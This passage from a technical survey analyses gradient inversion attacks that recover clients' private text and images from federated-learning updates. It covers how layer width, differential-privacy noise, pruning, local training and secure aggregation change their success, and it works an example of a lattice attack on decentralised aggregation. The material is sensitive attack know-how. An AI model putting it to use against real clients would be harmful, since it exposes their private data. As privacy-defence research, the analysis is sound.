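Adapters make that separation possible, because a client can change the number of neurons in the down-projection, r, without changing the token vectors. Chen and colleagues ran 1,280 trials on CoLA, with batch sizes from 1 to 256 and five rounds. In each trial, they compared the number of tokens inferred from the embedding adapter's gradient with the true number. The inferred number rose with the true one, then levelled off slightly below r. The inferred number was highest for Qwen2.5-7B, which had the widest adapter.

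The position of the ceiling matches the rank limit, but the number of correctly identified tokens should drop beyond r independent inputs rather than level off. The rank of the gradient does level off at r, so the trials may have measured how many independent directions the gradient contained. Alternatively, loose thresholds may have let through vectors slightly outside the span.

The result for Qwen is also weak evidence for a ceiling, because the number of neurons should rarely have limited recovery. By the paper's figures, Qwen's adapter had 2,048 neurons, while 256 average CoLA sentences contain about 1,970 words. Many of those words are repeated, and repeated words share a vector at Qwen's embedding adapter. The high counts show that this adapter had room for more tokens than the other two, but they don't show where recovery would have stopped.

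GPT-2 Large is a useful check because both papers attacked it on Rotten Tomatoes. *DAGER* used the query gradient, with a limit of 1,280, while Chen and colleagues' attack, UTR, used an adapter with 640 neurons. Both scored a ROUGE-1 of 100 on 32 reviews. On 64 reviews, totaling about 1,343 words, *DAGER* scored 44.1 and UTR scored 0.

Attention was one-directional in both experiments, as it is in LLaMa-2, where the score was 99.7 even for 128 reviews. This is further evidence that UTR failed on GPT-2 Large because the adapter had too few neurons, not because attention was one-directional.

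### Narrower adapters on the same model

In another test, Chen and colleagues varied the reduction factor, which is d divided by r. A factor of 8 therefore gives an adapter one eighth as wide as the token vector. They conclude that a larger factor makes the attack less successful. The values in their graph, matched to its legend in order, give these percentages of restored sentences:

| Reduction factor | 1 text | 2 texts | 4 texts | 8 texts | 16 texts | 32 texts |
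|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (r = d) | 90 | 88 | 85 | 82 | 78 | 72 |
| 2 | 95 | 92 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| 4 | 85 | 83 | 80 | 78 | 75 | 70 |
| 8 | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 | 72 | 68 |

On this reading, recovery doesn't change monotonically with width. It was best with a factor of 2, and the widest adapter came second at every batch size.

The gap between the best and worst adapters is largest for one text, at 15 points, and shrinks to 7 points for 32. The rank limit predicts the opposite, because a single short text fits into all four adapters and the results should diverge only as the batch grows. With a factor of 8, BERT's adapter would have only 96 neurons and GPT-2 Large's 160, too few for the roughly 246 words in 32 CoLA sentences. The attack still restored 68% of the sentences.

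Something other than the number of independent directions must have affected these scores. One possible cause is the tolerance for deciding whether a vector lies in the span. In a separate test with 32 texts, the share of restored sentences ranged from about 73% with the strictest tolerance to 93% with a looser one. With up to 16 texts, all four tolerances gave 100%, which also conflicts with the lower scores in the reduction-factor test. The reduction-factor test is therefore only weak evidence that narrower adapters leak less, and it does not justify choosing a particular r as a safeguard.

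### Image networks with different widths

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues made an early comparison of widths, using gradient matching to reconstruct single CIFAR-10 pictures from the gradients of ResNet-18, a convolutional network. They widened the network from 16 to 128 channels (filters per layer). With several restarts, the PSNR rose from 19 to almost 23 decibels, which means about 60% less squared error. Results varied more between runs on the wider networks, so an attacker needed more attempts to get the benefit. The researchers concluded that greater width requires more computation from the attacker but doesn't make the client safer.

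Width can help here even with one picture, because more filters give more mixtures of its patches while the number of unknown pixels stays the same. But the gain of about 4 decibels is modest, and part of it came from the extra restarts.

The tests in *SPEAR++* change the number of neurons and keep the data, the depth and the number of starting points fixed. All three hidden layers have the same width, and the attack uses the gradient of the first. The table compares two versions of the attack, one that minimises the sum of absolute values and one that minimises a smoother function. It gives the share of batches recovered almost perfectly, followed by the average PSNR:

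| Batch | Function | 1,000 neurons | 4,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images | Absolute values | 41%, 69.3 dB | 100%, 124.2 dB |
| | Smoother function | 0%, 18.8 dB | 92%, 93.6 dB |
| 150 images | Absolute values | 0%, 10.4 dB | 100%, 120.9 dB |
| | Smoother function | 0%, 12.2 dB | 0%, 32.6 dB |

This is much clearer evidence for the effect of m than any comparison of language models, because the length of each input, d, is 3,072 throughout and so can't explain the improvement.

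But this isn't evidence for the rank limit, because even the narrower network had far more neurons than the batch had images. The hard part was separating the inputs within the span, and more neurons made that search easier. With few neurons per image, the optimiser more often stopped at false solutions. The choice of function also mattered. On 150 images with 4,000 neurons, one version recovered every batch and the other recovered none, although the gradients contained the same kind of information.

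Dimitrov and colleagues found a different benefit from width in the original SPEAR attack. For batches of 20 images, wider layers reduced the number of attempts, but the success rate didn't depend on the network's width or depth as long as the layer had many more neurons than the batch had images. Their formula for the expected number of attempts depends on the batch size but not on the width m, and it closely matched the results for wide networks. Narrow networks needed more attempts than the formula predicts because their neurons violated some of its independence assumptions. Adding neurons should therefore do little to speed up the search once the layer is wide enough for the formula to hold.

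### Where extra width does not help

BERT base has the same d as GPT-2 base, but the span test recovers much less from it. On eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews, *DAGER* scored 37.1 on BERT and 100 on GPT-2, although the reviews contain only about 168 words, far below the limit of d = 768. The obstacle was the number of possible whole sentences that the attack had to check, not the gradient's rank.

Longer token vectors wouldn't reduce that number, and they would make each test slower because the estimated running time contains a factor of d² for both encoders and decoders. Going from 768 to 4,096 dimensions multiplies this factor by 28. TIGER's results on encoders suggest that a better search helps more.

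Extra neurons are also useless to an attacker if they are inactive, as most were in one of the ReLU layers that Bouros and Liavas attacked.

Li and Li's results are a less clear exception. On eight IMDB reviews, their version of *DAGER* had a ROUGE-1 of 68.2 with GPT-2 and 69.3 with GPT-J, whose token vectors are more than five times as long. The score with GPT-J should have been far higher if the reviews had filled GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and both scores should have been close to 100 if the reviews were short enough to fit.

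Something else probably limited the attack. On GPT-J, the same version scored only 94.8 for eight CoLA sentences, which together contain about 62 words and should be easy to recover in 4,096 dimensions. SOMP's scores on the IMDB reviews were also nearly equal, at 87.4 with GPT-2 and 88.4 with GPT-J, but this is less surprising because SOMP doesn't rely on the span test alone.

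## Noise, pruning, local training and aggregation

Almost all the results so far come from exact gradients that one client computed in one step. Clients can instead add noise to the gradients, delete small entries, train for several steps before they reply, or combine their updates with those of other clients. In the relation G = ΔX, noise hides the span of the inputs, pruning distorts it, and local training and aggregation add more inputs to it.

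### From an exact test to a statistical one

The usual way to add noise is DP-SGD, a training method designed to guarantee differential privacy. It shortens each example's gradient to a maximum length C, sums the gradients, and then adds a normally distributed random number to every entry of the sum. The standard deviation of these numbers is C times a setting called the noise multiplier.

Clipping alone doesn't hide the span, because clipping each example separately changes the proportions of the mixtures but not the vectors in them. The ratios also remain weighted averages of the inputs.

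Noise almost always raises the gradient to the highest rank its shape allows. The rows of a query gradient then span the whole space, so every vocabulary token passes the exact test, and the attacker can no longer read the number of inputs from the rank. Instead, the attacker has to look for directions in which the gradient is stronger than noise alone would make it. Noise with standard deviation σ produces singular values of up to about σ(√m + √d), or 55σ for a query projection in GPT-2. The attacker can still recover directions well above that level but not weaker ones, and tokens that depend on the weaker ones fall outside the estimated span. The attacker must then choose a threshold that balances rejecting true tokens against accepting wrong ones.

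### Bounds for a two-layer network

Liu and colleagues derived how each measure changes the error bounds for their two-layer network with random weights. In the table, σ₀ is the standard deviation of the noise added as a defence, ‖G‖ is the gradient's length before clipping, and p is the share of neurons that dropout switches off. The lower bounds assume noise of standard deviation σ in the gradient, and all the bounds omit constants and logarithms.

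| Measure | Upper bound for the tensor attack | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | n√(d/m) | σ√(d/m) |
| Clipping to length C | n√(d/m) | σ · max(1, ‖G‖/C) · √(d/m) |
| Noise | (n + σ₀)√(d/m) | σ√(d/m) |
| Clipping and noise | (n + σ₀ · max(1, ‖G‖/C))√(d/m) | σ · max(1, ‖G‖/C) · √(d/m) |
| Dropout | n√(d/((1 − p)m)) | σ√(d/((1 − p)m)) |
| Pruning | None proved | σ√(d/((1 − p̂)m)) |
| Two local steps | n√(d/m) | σ√(d/m) |

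Dropout effectively narrows the layer. Switching off 75% of the neurons doubles both bounds, and making the layer four times as wide cancels the effect.

For pruning, p̂ measures how much of the gradient's sensitivity to the inputs was in the deleted entries. If the smallest 90% of entries accounted for 19% of that sensitivity, the lower bound would rise by 11%. Liu and colleagues have no upper bound because pruning breaks the tensor method's assumption of normally distributed weights. They take this as a sign that pruning protects better, but an attacker may only need a different method.

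Their measurements on the widened ResNet-18 from the theory section broadly agree with the table. With eight pictures, the error in the recovered features was 0.175 without a defence and 0.179 with clipping. Pruning 70% of the entries raised it to 0.425, and noise of 0.01 raised it to 0.499.

Without clipping, a noise variance proportional to the number of neurons m is enough for differential privacy (see the theory section), because replacing one example can change each neuron's gradient by a limited amount, and the squared changes add up over the m neurons. The variance is of order m · log(1/δ)/ε, where ε limits how much one example can shift the probabilities of what the server sees, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

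Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore doubles this standard deviation. If the client adds that much noise, m cancels from the lower bound, which becomes √(d · log(1/δ)/ε). Widening the layer then no longer helps the attacker, but training gets worse because the noise grows with width while a typical gradient entry doesn't.

Liu and colleagues argue that differential privacy requires too much noise and is sometimes unnecessary. The linear network mentioned earlier, whose gradient reveals only a sum of the inputs, violates differential privacy but doesn't identify any single input without further knowledge. However, their calculation gives a sufficient amount of noise rather than the minimum, and it leaves out the clipping that DP-SGD uses to limit the noise.

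### How much noise stops the attacks

Chen and colleagues tested their adapter attack, UTR, with a clipping length of 1. The table gives approximate ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores:

| Noise multiplier | BERT | GPT-2 Large | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 1.5 | 15 / 15 | 13 / 17 | 0 / 0 |
| 2.0 | below 2 / below 2 | below 2 / below 2 | 0 / 0 |
| 3.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

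The paper's text gives lower thresholds, with scores below 2 at a multiplier of 1.0 and zero at 1.5. Either way, the attack stopped working somewhere in a very wide interval above 0.01. The server adds the noise here, after combining the clients' gradients. This can protect against people who later see the model, but not against a server that reads the gradients first. To be protected from the server, the clients would have to add noise before sending their gradients.

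Chen and colleagues conclude that enough noise to stop the attack makes the model unusable. They consider 80% to 82% accuracy necessary for practical use, and BERT's accuracy fell from about 81.2% to 69.2%. But they measured the lower figure at a noise multiplier of 10, five times the level at which the attack's score had already fallen below 2. They give no accuracy for multipliers between 1.5 and 2.0, so the accuracy lost by stopping the attack is unknown.

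Li and colleagues attacked single components of BERT and reached a more pessimistic conclusion about noise. They used one SST-2 text at a time and a clipping length of 1. The last column gives the Matthews correlation between the trained model's answers and the true labels, which is 1 when every answer is correct and 0 when the answers are unrelated to the labels.

| Noise multiplier | ε | ROUGE-1, all gradients | ROUGE-1, first query gradient | F1 score of the model | Matthews correlation |
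|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁸ | 80.6 | 69.8 | 0.891 | 0.773 |
| 0.1 | 575 | 79.5 | 69.3 | 0.855 | 0.709 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 76.8 | 68.0 | 0.710 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 0.675 | 0 |

In these results, noise makes the model useless before it protects the text. At a noise multiplier of 0.5, the model's scores were consistent with labeling every review positive, but the attack still recovered about three quarters of the words.

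That is hard to reconcile with the size of the noise. Adding noise of 0.5 to each of BERT's 109 million gradient entries would produce a noise vector about 5,000 times as long as the clipped gradient. Gradient matching should then have almost no signal to use, so the attacked gradients may have contained less noise than the table indicates. The results are therefore weak evidence that noise fails to protect text.

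Bouros and Liavas avoid part of this problem by reporting the signal-to-noise ratio. At 0 decibels, the clipped gradient and the noise have the same squared length, and at −15 decibels the noise's squared length is about 32 times the gradient's. They used batches of 32 pictures. They added noise only when collecting the gradients, so their tests don't show how the noise would affect training.

Some pictures remained recognisable down to about 0 decibels for the small fully connected network and −15 decibels for VGG-16, which correspond to noise multipliers of only 0.0046 and 0.0026. The soft variants of the attack, which allow a reconstruction to leave the estimated span, generally worked best under noise. This makes sense if noise shifts the estimated span, because the hard variants would then force every reconstruction into the wrong span.

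Network size also changes the effect of noise. VGG-16 has about 75 times as many parameters as the small network, so the same multiplier adds about 75 times as much squared noise to a gradient of limited length, which favours the client. But the gradient of a large layer is also more redundant. With 32 inputs, the gradient of VGG-16's first linear layer can be described with fewer than 1% as many numbers as it has entries, compared with about 7% in the small network. An attacker who keeps only the 32 strongest directions therefore removes a larger share of the noise from VGG-16. This probably explains why its features were still recoverable at a lower signal-to-noise ratio, even though a smaller multiplier was enough to hide them.

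### Deleting the small entries

Gradient pruning sets the entries with the smallest absolute values to zero. In the earlier example with two inputs, the rows of G were (1, 1, 3), (2, −1, 3) and (3, 0, 6). Pruning every entry smaller than 2 in absolute value leaves (0, 0, 3), (2, 0, 3) and (3, 0, 6). These rows span all vectors whose second entry is zero, so the first input, (1, 0, 2), still passes the test, but the second, (0, 1, 1), now fails.

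UTR tolerated substantial pruning. After Chen and colleagues removed 90% of the gradient entries, ROUGE-1 was still about 65 on BERT and GPT-2 Large and 60 on Qwen. It fell to about 25 when they removed 99% and below 5 when they removed 99.9%. They consider pruning an unreliable defense and expect removing 99.9% to make the model useless, though they report no accuracy for that setting.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite verdict with CIFAR-10 pictures and ResNet-18. They ran four attacks against each defence and counted only the one with the lowest pixel error. These are their results for batches of eight pictures:

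| Defence | Lowest error of the four attacks | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to length 2 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Deleting a random 90% of entries | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.54 |
| Pruning the smallest 70% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Pruning the smallest 90% | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Pruning the smallest 99% | 0.29 | 0.73 |

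Pruning 90% of the gradient protected better than the strongest noise, with a far lower training loss. However, the losses fluctuate. For example, clipping to length 4 ended with a lower loss than the milder clipping to length 8.

The disagreement with Chen and colleagues may come from the difference between text and image data. An attacker can still use a damaged gradient to pick the right word from a list, while errors in a reconstructed picture remain visible. The ranking also depends on the four attacks, which weren't designed to reconstruct the missing entries.

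An attacker could in principle try to recover the deleted entries, because the original gradient has low rank. With 90% of its entries gone, a query gradient in GPT-2 base keeps about 59,000 numbers, which is more than the number of free values in a 768 by 768 matrix of rank 39. For token vectors of 4,096 numbers, the same calculation allows a rank of about 210. Having enough numbers doesn't guarantee recovery, particularly when the client deletes entries by size rather than at random, but these counts suggest that a fixed pruning rate protects fewer tokens as models get wider.

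### Training for several steps before replying

A client that takes T plain gradient steps with learning rate η changes a weight matrix by

−η(Δ₁X₁ + … + Δ_TX_T)

The inputs to the first transformer block stay the same at every step. If X contains all the client's tokens, the total weight change is therefore −η(Δ₁ + … + Δ_T)X, where the error signals are zero for tokens missing from a step. The rows of this change span the same space as the inputs as long as the summed error signals remain linearly independent. In the second block, the inputs shift as the first block's weights change, so the span test becomes approximate.

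*DAGER* tested local training on GPT-2 with 16 Rotten Tomatoes reviews per client. By default, the client went through the reviews ten times in groups of four, or 40 steps in total, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The recovered text had a ROUGE-1 score of 95.4, compared with 98.4 after two passes and 96.0 after twenty. Raising the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁴ had a larger effect, reducing the score to 84.2. Groups of two gave 93.2, and using all 16 reviews in every step gave 100.

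These clients had little text, about 336 words in total. Local training offers more protection when it covers more data, because all the distinct inputs count towards the layer's limit. With reviews of this length, the client with 600 examples described earlier would exceed that limit, since it would have about 12,600 words, or 16 times the token-vector length of GPT-2 base and three times that of LLaMa-2 7B.

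Liu and colleagues also treat extra data as a larger batch in their theory. Their bound for the tensor attack grows with the total number of inputs when two steps use different data, but its order stays the same when the steps repeat one batch. In their feature test with eight pictures, the error rose only from 0.175 to 0.202 after three steps and 0.223 after five.

### Adding up the clients' updates

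Under secure aggregation, the server sees the clients' combined update. For a linear layer, this update has the same form as the gradient of one large batch, so the span test works until the inputs of all clients together reach the layer's limit. If each client's text adds 100 independent token vectors, the test works for up to seven clients on a layer that takes GPT-2 base's token vectors as input, and for up to 40 on one that takes LLaMa-2 7B's. On an adapter with r = 64, the test fails even for a single client.

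Below the limit, the server can still recover the texts but can't tell which client wrote each one. Above it, an attacker needs a method that doesn't depend on the span, such as altering the weights, which Fowl and colleagues did to separate tokens from more than 100 users.

Decentralised learning has no central server. Each participant, or node, trains a model and then averages it with the models of its neighbours in a network. Under secure aggregation, a node receives only the weighted sum of the models, not its neighbours' individual models or the weights. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that nodes with different neighbours can combine their sums to recover the hidden models.

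Take one number from the models of three honest nodes: 5,213, 8,047 and 2,966. Suppose four colluding nodes obtain these sums, without knowing which neighbours contributed to which:

| Colluding node | Hidden contributors | Sum it sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | 13,260 |
| 2 | Second and third | 11,013 |
| 3 | First and third | 8,179 |
| 4 | All three | 16,226 |

The first three sums add up to exactly twice the fourth. A relation with such small coefficients is unlikely to be a coincidence among large numbers, so it must also hold for each honest node's pattern of appearances. If 1 means that a node contributed to a sum and 0 means that it didn't, only three non-zero patterns satisfy the relation: (1, 0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). These are the true patterns, and solving linear equations with them gives the hidden numbers.

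The full attack first subtracts the contributions of the colluding nodes and converts weights and models to whole numbers. It then uses lattice reduction, a family of methods from cryptography, to find short whole-number relations like the one above. Contributions can have different weights, but each contribution's weight is the same for every number in its model. Yu and colleagues tested the attack on image, text and tabular data, and used the recovered updates to reconstruct training examples.

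The attack assumes that all participants follow the protocol but some share what they see. Once the easy cases are solved, there must be at least as many colluding nodes as honest ones whose models they want to separate. The colluders' neighbourhoods must also differ, because in a fully connected network with equal weights, every node gets the same sum and adding colluders reveals nothing new. The attackers recover exact updates only in the first round, when all nodes start from the same weights. In later rounds, they recover a neighbour's model after local training but don't know the weights it started from.

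None of this directly threatens a central server's single sum of all updates in a round. In a sparse decentralised network, however, the attack can undo the protection of a large combined batch by leaving the attacker with one client's update. The layer's limit then applies only to that client's inputs.

### Whether the attacks need unrealistic conditions

*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) tested existing attacks in realistic federated training and found that none recovered clients' data effectively, even without a defence. The experiments behind some attacks also give reason to doubt that they would work in realistic training. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the batch statistics the network uses for normalisation. Li and colleagues attacked at most four short texts at a time and left network delays, asynchronous updates and differences between clients'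 data to future work.

Feng and colleagues (2025) replied with GRAB, the attack compared with SOMP earlier, which is built for practical language-model training. One obstacle in such training is dropout, which randomly switches off entries while the client trains. GRAB treats the pattern of switched-off entries as another unknown and searches for it together with the text.

Under GPT-2's standard settings, dropout would also make the exact span test, with its threshold of 10⁻⁵, reject true tokens. It sets 10% of the entries in the token vectors to zero before the first block, so the vector that enters the query projection no longer matches the one the attacker computes. But a true token's vector would have only about 32% of its length outside the span, compared with 70% for a random vector in a batch of 391 tokens, so a looser test might still tell the two apart in the first block.

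The choice of optimiser could be a greater obstacle. The calculation for several local steps assumes plain gradient steps, but many people train transformers with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. Adam's first step moves almost all weights by the same amount, so the change reveals little more than the sign of each gradient entry and is no longer a sum of multiples of the inputs. This protects only clients who run Adam themselves and return changed weights, not those who send gradients to the server.

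In real use, the keyboard-prediction system cited by Fowl and colleagues averaged about 1,600 words per update. If each word counts as one token, that is twice the span test's limit for GPT-2 base, but about 40% of the limit for a model with token vectors of 4,096 numbers.
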